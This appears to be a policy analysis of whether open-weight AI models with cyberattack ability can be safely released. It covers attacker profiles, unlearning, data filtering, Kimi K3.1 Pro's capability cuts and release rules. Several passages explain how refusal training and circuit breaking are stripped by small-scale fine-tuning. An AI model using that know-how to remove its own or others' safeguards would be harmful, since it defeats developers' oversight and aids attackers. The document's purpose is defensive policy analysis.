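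On cyber tests, an uncensored model may often score about the same as the original because the original did not refuse the tasks. Neither GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench nor gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests refused any cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not have raised their scores. A developer that tests only an uncensored version of such a model will learn little beyond what the ordinary tests showed. The main uncertainty is how much skill further training and better tools could add.

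### Which attacker?

Since U(B) depends on B, a test result is hard to interpret unless the developer states which attacker it assumes. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that their descriptions of attackers ranged from detailed to non-existent. The start-up Magic describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others write only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, even though they have the least control after release.

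Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they design a test, using six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The levels for money, with costs in 2026 dollars, are based on what real attackers have spent and what computing costs:

| Money available | Examples Zhang gives |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | A consumer subscription to an AI model |
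| $1,000 to $50,000 | Basic malware packages; heavy use of a hosted model |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Processors for fine-tuning an open-weight model |
| $1 million to $10 million | The Conti ransomware gang's campaigns; malicious fine-tuning as in the gpt-oss study |
| Over $10 million | State or near-state programmes; training a leading model from scratch |

One of Zhang's sample profiles is a five-person criminal group with fair AI skills, rented equipment and moderate funds that knows little about its target and wants results within a week. To find out how much a model would help such a group, a tester might give a small team several sessions with it over a few days and see whether it speeds up the team's research on the target. A state agency that can fine-tune the model for six months calls for a completely different test. Even whether to give the model five attempts at a task or a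 hundred depends on the attacker's time and money.

Stating the profile makes the claim specific enough to argue about, though it doesn't remove the gap between L and U(B). An outside expert can check the claim that "no group with $50,000 and one month could do this", but not that "the model is safe". A developer could still choose a weak attacker and then pass its own test. Zhang proposes independent audits and a public register of profiles, recorded before the results are known, which would make this easier to spot.

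### Why the result goes out of date

Released weights remain available indefinitely. Anything an attacker can do with them in 2026 will still be possible in 2028, and more will have become possible by then. Unless computing becomes more expensive, U(B) can therefore only rise over time, while L stays at its value on the day of the test.

Better tools, such as software that divides a long attack among several agents, can improve a model's results without changing its weights. Newer models can also help older ones, much as Lebovic's paired models complemented each other, and a developer cannot test its model alongside models that do not yet exist.

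New training methods have a similar effect. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer can raise its performance well above what its developer advertised. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how attackers could train an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from a stronger closed model to give it some of that model's scientific ability. If this also works for hacking, attackers could use each new closed model to improve weights that are already public.

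Cheaper computing would put the same attack within reach of more people. Suppose a malicious fine-tuning run costs $4 million today and the price halves every two years. After six years it would cost $500,000, which moves it down a level in Zhang's table, from the budget of a large ransomware gang to that of a much smaller group.

Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever training methods, tools or the way a model is released change materially. This is sensible for the next model but comes too late for one that is already public. The only remedy at the time of release is a safety margin, which means the most capable version tested should fall well short of the level that would worry the developer.

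How much ageing matters depends on what else attackers can get. Someone who wants to hack a company in late 2026 has little reason to spend millions on improving gpt-oss when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are free to download. As long as developers keep publishing stronger models, the old ones become irrelevant before anyone has fully exploited them. But if developers start to withhold their best models, the strongest weights already public will remain the best available for years, and attackers will have more reason to invest in them.

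### Is the developer's own attempt good enough?

Nobody can test every version others might make, but there is a good case that a well-equipped developer's attempt comes close enough to what attackers will achieve. OpenAI had better training software than almost any attacker and engineers who knew the model, and it assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget. An attacker with far greater resources could probably train their own model or hire skilled hackers, and so would need gpt-oss less.

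Most people who download a model are also far below this level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but it still identifies highly motivated attackers as a concern. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing and expertise to run and fine-tune that well-resourced groups account for most of this risk. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less in today's money.

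However, limited budgets protect the public only if every attacker has to do the work alone. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The same applies to a version that is better at hacking. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable group willing to share its work, which may be much larger than the typical attacker's. Running a very large model would still be expensive, but someone who buys a few hours of computing doesn't need to know how to train one.

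Cybercriminals also have more money than most terrorists. Zhang puts the cost of Conti's campaigns in the same range as that of the gpt-oss study, so OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had roughly the budget of a real criminal gang. States can spend more. An intelligence agency may also have a private collection of undisclosed software flaws, which is the kind of training material that Wallace and colleagues lacked. A developer has to finish testing before its release date, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the weights are useful.

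The gpt-oss study is good evidence about what ordinary criminals could have done with that model in 2025. It is weaker evidence about states and offers little about stronger models or later years. The argument also works only for developers as well equipped as OpenAI. If a small company fine-tunes its own model and finds nothing alarming, a larger competitor or a government might still get dangerous capabilities out of the same weights.

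A smaller developer could ask a better-equipped organisation to attempt the fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to the weights for this reason. The developer would have to trust the auditor with the weights, and both would have to guard any modified versions the auditor made. If one of those versions were dangerous, a theft from the test machines would put it in outsiders' hands, which is the outcome the test was meant to prevent. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their modified models private.

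## Can dangerous cyber abilities be removed before release?

A developer that finds worrying abilities in its model can withhold the weights or try to weaken the model before publishing it. It can train the model to refuse, make it unlearn dangerous knowledge, or leave that material out of its training from the start. Once the weights are public, the value of any of these changes depends mostly on how much work an outsider needs to reverse it.

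### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Refusal training, which uses harmful requests paired with refusals, changes how a model tends to use its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's existing abilities. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, cites research that traces refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity and to the first few tokens of its answer. Someone who has the weights therefore has to change little to remove the refusals, and Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to do it.

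Unlearning is an attempt to suppress the knowledge itself. In a leading method called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject no longer produces the internal activity it used to, while the activity for other text stays the same. The model then answers as if it had never studied the subject, but the knowledge can often be recovered. O'Brien and colleagues write that outsiders can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.

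Claims of better resistance need outside checks. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, notes that researchers often report that their new defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training on huge amounts of text, and that it is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training and unlearning leave much of the dangerous knowledge in the weights, whereas an attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to collect the material and train the model on it.

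A developer can also combine these methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes research in which a new model learned from the outputs of a model that had gone through unlearning. The new model could match one trained only on harmless data, but the developer has to pay for training twice.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtering of training data on biology. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible harmful uses. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed just over 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents in the final training phase and kept those it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the share discarded in that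 phase. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. It tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, it scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general abilities.

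Next, the team tried to put the knowledge back.

| Attack | Filtered models | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text | Resisted | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| The same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text | Unaffected | Quickly stopped working |
| A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning together with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

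The result for unrelated text means that an ordinary customer could accidentally remove circuit breaking by adapting a model to its own documents. Adding filtering to circuit breaking made the models more resistant to some attacks, but no defense the team tried withstood the combination of attacks in the last row. The team also taught the models false information about biological threats, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

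The attack ran for ten thousand steps, much longer than in most earlier studies. It took 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per processor-hour. If the discarded documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main phase, and the attack used 305 million, less than 1% of that. Much of the discarded text was harmless, so an attacker wouldn't need all of it. But the experiment doesn't show what someone could achieve with a few thousand dollars and a better collection of documents. The team was also testing its own defence, which is the situation *TamperBench* warns about.

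On the problem of dangerous passages in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker who can find the text with a search tool can also read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is strongest when the danger lies in knowing a fact. It is weaker if the model is an agent that can look up a manual and then carry out a long series of steps itself.

Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI did it. They find that filtering works better for entire scientific fields than for niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds filtering more promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data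 filtering* cites evidence that it can be harder to teach a model when to refuse if it has seen less of the subject.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require understanding how the program can go wrong. The two tasks are so close that models tested on ExploitBench work out their attacks from the patch. A developer that removed every patch, bug report and security test from its training data would probably also remove much of what teaches a model to write reliable software.

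The developer would also lose customers, because many people pay for a model that can program, while few need one that knows how to make a virus spread more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses coding as its example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, since systems that can code could also assist offensive cyber operations.

Thinking Machines is researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. It disputes the common assumption that such abilities appear automatically as models get smarter. In its example, biology, much of the relevant knowledge consists of experimental results, such as the right conditions or reagents for a procedure. A model can't work these out and has to read them somewhere, so a developer could withhold them without affecting ordinary use. The company presents this as a hypothesis, and its supporting evidence,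 including *Deep Ignorance*, is also from biology.

Thinking Machines names two ways it could be wrong. A capable model might work out what the developer filtered, and dangerous technical knowledge might be too hard to separate from the ordinary kind. Both objections are stronger for hacking. A language model can't run a virology experiment, but it can run a program, see it crash, change the input and try again. It can therefore learn by practice much of what a filter removed from its training data.

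The blurry line between hacking and defensive security also makes filtering difficult in practice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that unwanted text often appears inside harmless documents, so discarding whole documents throws away good data. In software, a flaw and its repair may be in the same file. Removing only the dangerous passages would save more of the file, but someone still has to decide which passages are dangerous. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering because the two are so closely intertwined.

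Even if a filter worked, an attacker could easily replace the missing material. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity work, assembled a mixed corpus of about 46.8 billion tokens for further training, selecting security text from public web data. It collected another 0.7 billion tokens from trusted security sources. That smaller set alone is more than twice as large as the biology text in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Such text won't necessarily teach a model to build exploits, but a shortage of training text is unlikely to stop an attacker.

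Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports. For biology, a developer might be able to follow this rule and still publish a useful model. If coding and hacking abilities can't be separated, the rule would eventually require developers to keep their best coding models closed, which is a much larger sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous cyber abilities can be partly separated from general ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that at release, Kimi K3 was close to the leading closed models on popular general benchmarks but far behind them in cyber ability. Skills within hacking also vary. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploiting flaws than at evading detection. Programmers rarely need to hide from a security team, so a developer might be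 able to leave out evasion without making the model much less useful to its customers. Finding flaws is harder to leave out because defenders want that skill as much as attackers do.

Much of a model's skill at exploits also seems to come from practice after pretraining, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests. A developer can therefore hold back some hacking ability by leaving out that practice, but anyone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable exercises can provide it later.

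### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

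Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November and published them that day, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. The licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without them. It used its own test, xdev-bench-hard, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The scores below come from Moonshot, except Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench, which UK AISI / CAISI measured. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score on the in-house test, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives most of the others.

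| Model | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 100% |

Constantin and AsiaOne both note that nobody had independently checked Moonshot's figures at launch. If the figures are right, the new model gained 47.7 percentage points over Kimi K3 on the in-house test and would have gained 57.2 without the cuts, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain.

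Whether Moonshot met its aim depends on what "the absolute frontier" means. The released model is clearly behind the best closed models. On the in-house test, the cuts lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek, another open-weight model, to just below it. But on ExploitBench it scored about 20 points higher than GLM-5.3, the only other open-weight model with a score in Moonshot's comparison. It also led GLM-5.3 on another exploit benchmark, ExploitGym, by 20.7% to 15.0%. Moonshot may therefore have extended the open-weight frontier on the two exploit benchmarks but not on the in-house test.

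The cuts also differ from the method in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the filtered knowledge was never in the weights. IT之家 reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, with extensive further reinforcement learning. Unless Moonshot had already filtered Kimi K3's training data, K3.1 Pro started with anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking, including whatever let the older model take over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. K3.1 Pro may therefore lack the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found.

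### What a drop of 9.5 points would mean

The drop may be smaller than it looks. All five published scores on xdev-bench-hard are consistent with a set of 21 problems, of which the models solved 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19. Moonshot may have used a larger set or averaged several runs, but if it ran each model once on 21 problems, the cuts lowered the score by two problems, and the two versions failed six between them. If two equally capable models had six failures between them at random, one would fail at least two more problems than the other about two-thirds of the time. A drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

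If the drop is real, its importance depends on the attack. Suppose the two scores are the chances of building a working exploit in one attempt, and that attempts are independent. An attack that needs five exploits in a row would succeed

0.905⁵ ≈ 61%

of the time with the uncut version and

0.81⁵ ≈ 35%

with the released one. That is a substantial reduction. But if the attacker can try each exploit twice, the released model's chance at each stage rises to 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%, and its chance of completing all five to about 83%. On a private copy of the software, the attacker can therefore more than make up for the cuts by running the model again, unless the failures come from a skill it lacks entirely.

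DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, also limits what Moonshot's cuts can achieve. If Moonshot's scores are right, an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro slightly too weak can use V4.1-Flash instead. The cuts would matter more if other developers made similar ones.

The biggest unknown is whether fine-tuning can restore the cyber abilities removed from K3.1 Pro before release, and nobody appears to have published a test of this. Extra hacking training barely helped gpt-oss in the earlier study, but OpenAI had already trained that model extensively in related skills, so the result offers little reassurance about K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has shown that a similar version of K3.1 Pro can do better, so the released model probably has room to improve.

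A recovery test would fine-tune the released model on a budget B, measure its new score s(B), and calculate how much of the lost ability has come back:

R(B) = (s(B) − 81.0) / (90.5 − 81.0).

R is 0 if the cuts held and 1 if fine-tuning has undone them. A developer could report the budget at which R reaches 0.5, which would be far more informative than the original drop. If the in-house test really has 21 problems, it is much too small for this, since solving one more problem would raise R by 0.5. Distinguishing a model that solves 81% of problems from one that solves 90.5% would take about 210 problems for each version, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

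Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro would cost far more than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, roughly 15 times as many as the models in that paper, and its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Most individuals could not afford the work, but a well-funded group could, and it could then share the fine-tuned model.

Moonshot is best placed to run the recovery test because it has the original model, with its dangerous cyber abilities intact, to compare against. As long as it keeps the original, it also has to protect weights more dangerous than the ones it published.

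## What test result should stop or delay a release?

After testing a model, and perhaps trying to weaken it, a developer needs a rule for deciding from the test results whether to publish the weights. Developers and policy researchers have proposed four kinds. A developer could withhold any model above a fixed level of capability, or any model that adds too much to what attackers can already do. It could also delay release for a set time while defenders prepare, or until there is evidence that they are ready. The four rules lead to different decisions about Kimi K3, which outperformed every earlier open-weight model in the government tests of July 2026.

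### A fixed level of capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both sort models into levels of danger and set a consequence for each level. For OpenAI's Critical level, the table uses the plain-language description from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

| Level | What the model could do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Significantly increase existing routes to severe harm | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
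| OpenAI: Critical (cyber) | Discover new software flaws and build attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps | Safeguards during development as well |
| Meta: Moderate or lower | Not substantially contribute to any catastrophic scenario | Deployment allowed |
| Meta: High | Substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario once deployed | Deployment only if safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate |
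| Meta: Critical | Contribute substantially while still in development, or make a scenario possible that nothing else would | Further development only if the risk is acceptable |

Meta's catastrophic scenarios include breaking into an organisation with security typical of its kind, and exploiting flaws in popular software that expert teams would need at least a month to find. A scenario counts only if the damage is very large and the attack is much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI.

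A developer can set a fixed capability level that would stop a release before it has a finished model to sell, and a competitor's release doesn't change that level. It can also decide in advance what to do if the tests are inconclusive. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. It delayed the model and did not confirm the rating until 1 September. Stopping when a dangerous level can't be ruled out is even more sensible for open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

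The levels are hard to define, however. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and points out that its definition requires "automating", though a model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, adds that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice. A level may therefore become outdated. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

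A developer can still sell a closed model rated High if it monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a High rating amounts to a ban on publication unless the safeguards trained into the weights can survive tampering. Meta says its standards apply to both open and closed releases. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and they can also improve it.

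One way to set the lower level is to subtract what attackers might add. If T is the highest score that a developer is willing to see in anyone's hands, and g is the gain others could achieve through further training, the released model should score no more than

T − g.

Suppose T is 57.2% on ExploitBench, the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai gained 30 points between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. If attackers could add as much to a released model, the limit for release would be 27.2%, and Kimi K3, at 32.2%, would be over it. Most attackers could not add that much, so the limit depends heavily on which attackers the developer is worried about.

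### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with tools and models available to all. If H₁ is the harm to expect with the new weights public, and H₀ the harm to expect without them, the marginal risk is

H₁ − H₀.

A dangerous model can still have a low marginal risk if attackers already have something just as good. Withholding such a model would deprive legitimate users of it and barely hinder attackers.

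When Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026, it relied mainly on its conclusion that they were unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. Besides peak ability, it considered whether the models' handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use.

The threshold for stopping or delaying a release depends on which capabilities count as already available. Kimi K3 scored 7.8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but 44 points lower than the leading US closed models. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot later aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that frontier includes closed models, an open-weight model could match the best model in the world and still meet that aim.

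Closed models are a poor baseline because the public can't use their full capability. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* gives OpenAI's own figures for how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 1.5% with its standard safeguards, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and supplies only to vetted customers, completes 95.0%. A criminal with an ordinary account gets a completion rate much closer to 1.5%, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets everything the model can do. A fairer baseline would be the best public weights plus what closed models will do for an ordinary user.

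### How small steps add up

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models was based on "a moving target". Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

Suppose a reviewer accepts Kimi K3's 7.8-point lead over GLM-5.2 as small, and then accepts further steps of the same size. After n more releases, the best open-weight score is

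32.2 + 7.8n.

After five steps the score is 71.2%, and after six it is 79.0%, above the 76.2% that the leading US models averaged in July 2026. No step is larger than the one the reviewer accepted at the start. The weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out 41 days apart, so at that pace the six steps would take about eight months. More generally, if a rule allows each release to exceed the best public weights by up to ε points, n releases can raise the public level by nε, and the rule does not limit n.

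The actual steps were much larger. GLM-5.3 scored 22.2 points more than Kimi K3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 20.3 points more than GLM-5.3. If the developers' own figures for the last two models are right, the open-weight record on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% in June 2026 to 74.7% in November. A limit of 10 points per release would have allowed Kimi K3 but stopped the next two models, which account for most of that increase. But a developer could get round the limit by publishing intermediate versions. Three releases that each gained 7.4 points would have matched GLM-5.3's gain over Kimi K3.

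The limit also can't be very small, because GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores differed by three points. A reviewer who allows for errors of that size will sometimes treat a real increase of two or three points as no increase.

Fixing the baseline at a particular date would stop the drift. A rule might allow open-weight models to score up to 20 points more than the best public model of June 2026, which makes the limit 44.4%. Kimi K3 would pass and GLM-5.3 would not. But this is again a fixed capability level, and it has the same weakness that after someone publishes a model at 54%, everyone else is still forbidden from publishing one at 45%. Meta goes furthest in this direction by comparing an attack with what would be feasible without any frontier AI, so other companies' releases never make its own models look safer.

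### What can one developer achieve alone?

People who defend judging releases by marginal risk reply that withholding one model achieves little when equally good ones are public. Events after Kimi K3's release partly support them, since attackers could have downloaded a stronger model, GLM-5.3, about a month later even if Moonshot had withheld the weights. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, a column published a week after Kimi K3's launch, argues that trying to enforce a ban on such models would be futile and that people should prepare for a world where anyone can download powerful AI.

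The reply holds only if existing open-weight models are as capable as the new one. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, no other open-weight model had done as well in the two institutes' tests. Withholding it would have gained only about a month, but that is longer than Moonshot allowed for outside testing.

Marginal risk also depends on whether the developer compares its model with those already public or with those it expects others to release. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, all better than anything available for download. If each assumes that the other two will release theirs, each judges the marginal risk of its own release to be zero, and all three go ahead. Attackers then have a much better model than before. If the companies compare their models only with weights that are already public, none of them can use this reasoning to justify releasing first.

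But once one company goes first, the others are free to follow. A marginal-risk standard therefore restrains the industry only as much as it restrains the least cautious company. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

### Time for defenders to prepare

A third approach accepts that dangerous abilities will eventually become public and tries to control when. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window". If defenders first get a closed model of comparable ability at time t, and need D months to prepare, the developer should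 publish no earlier than

t + D.

Security researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw privately and give the manufacturer time to fix it before publishing the details. Thinking Machines draws the same comparison. A delay harms researchers and other legitimate users less than a permanent ban, and it doesn't require the developer to show that the model will be safe forever.

D is hard to choose. The Next Web calls OpenAI's bet on a closing window reasonable but unfalsifiable, since nobody can prove that the window closed at the right moment. Recent discoveries give some idea of the patching work involved. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously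 unknown. OpenAI has sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. At ten a week, the maintainers would need about seven months to deal with them, and users would then have to install the updates.

A required delay makes a difference only if it is longer than the gap by which open-weight models already trail closed ones. The two open-weight models AISI tested in July trailed by four to seven months with no rule requiring it. A three-month delay would therefore have changed nothing for them, while a nine-month delay would have held both back.

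It is also unclear what date a delay should be counted from. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. A bank in that group could start preparing in April, but a small software project outside it had to wait until it could get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Is everyone else ready?

In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed that developers consider both the model and the organisations and tools that would have to cope with its misuse. Companies that can patch quickly and catch attacks in progress provide one layer of defence, and research into defensive uses of AI provides another. Under this approach, the developer would widen access in steps, choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each step.

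The steps might begin with a hosted service for a limited group, then move to monitored access for the public and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. The provider may then publish the weights, but this is not automatic. Progress depends on evidence about defences rather than a fixed delay, so a model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later if defences improve, even if the model doesn't change.

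Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has no complete standard yet. It has not yet decided what evidence justifies moving to the next step, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause the process or how to measure readiness, though it plans to publish more detail. Without a measure of readiness, a developer can justify either publishing or withholding a model by choosing which evidence to cite. A usable rule might require, for example, that most organisations in certain essential industries install critical updates within two weeks. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the intermediate steps, because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

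The Inkling decision barely tested the idea. The main point made about readiness was that defenders were already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level, which is the marginal-risk argument again. A decision about a model clearly stronger than any with public weights would be a real test.

### Four rules applied to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was such a model, at least by the scores available before its release.

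| Rule | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | No complete exploit in 41 tasks; one takeover of a weakly defended network in ten attempts | Publish, if the limit is OpenAI's Critical level and applies to the model as tested |
| Marginal risk | 7.8 points above GLM-5.2 and six steps further on the range; far below closed models | Publish only if that increase is acceptable or closed models count as available |
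| Delay | Closed models had passed its ExploitBench score by April at the latest | Publish if three months is enough; wait until as late as October if defenders need six |
| Readiness | No agreed measure of how well defenders could cope | Keep the model hosted until there is evidence |

Measured against a fixed level of capability, Kimi K3 is well short of Critical, which involves many well-protected systems. It failed nine times to take over the simulated network, even though the network had no active defenders. OpenAI's High level is harder to apply, because the model did automate an entire attack once.

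The verdict changes if the limit applies to what others could make from the weights. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3 and reports that it scored 74.7%, even after Moonshot tried to reduce its hacking ability. A company or government with similar resources could presumably have built a similarly capable model from the same public weights, but a small criminal group probably could not.

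The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3 depends on the baseline. The relevant measure of what an attacker gained on 27 July is its lead over GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, instead emphasises its larger gap to the US models, which makes the release look harmless. That gap is of little use in measuring the attacker's gain, because the attacker could not download those models.

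These verdicts all rest on a single exploit benchmark and ten runs on one cyber range. The published scores did not justify withholding Kimi K3 indefinitely, but they were a good reason to finish the tests before releasing it.

### Two frameworks that combine the rules

*Beyond the binary*, which CFG completed in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, proposes tiers in which openness depends on how well a developer has demonstrated safety. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their records. A more cautious option is to let researchers experiment with the model in a sandbox without holding the weights.

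CFG wants government AI institutes to develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't propose specific levels. It accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Restricted downloads are risky because a single leak makes the weights public permanently. If 200 laboratories receive a copy, even if each has only an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sandboxed testing avoids this risk, but researchers can do less with the model.

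Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, sorts releases into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk remains broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
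| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks | Suspend the release and reassess |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience. The red lines work like fixed capability levels, and resilience is close to Thinking Machines' idea of readiness. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This approach allows for local circumstances, but two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

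Marginal risk mainly guides how much testing a model needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while those well below need only lighter measures. Kimi K3 would probably have needed only the lighter measures. An open-weight model's position relative to the best closed models can also change without any change to the model itself. Moonshot reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, so even an open-weight model that scores 74.7% is now about 25 points below the frontier.

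Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The review would help only if it could lead to a stricter limit. A numerical limit set in advance, such as a maximum total increase per year, would be harder to dismiss when a developer has a finished model ready to release.

### A stage with a fixed end date

Formally, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in stages. It hosted the model from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to The Decoder, it released a technical report with the weights.

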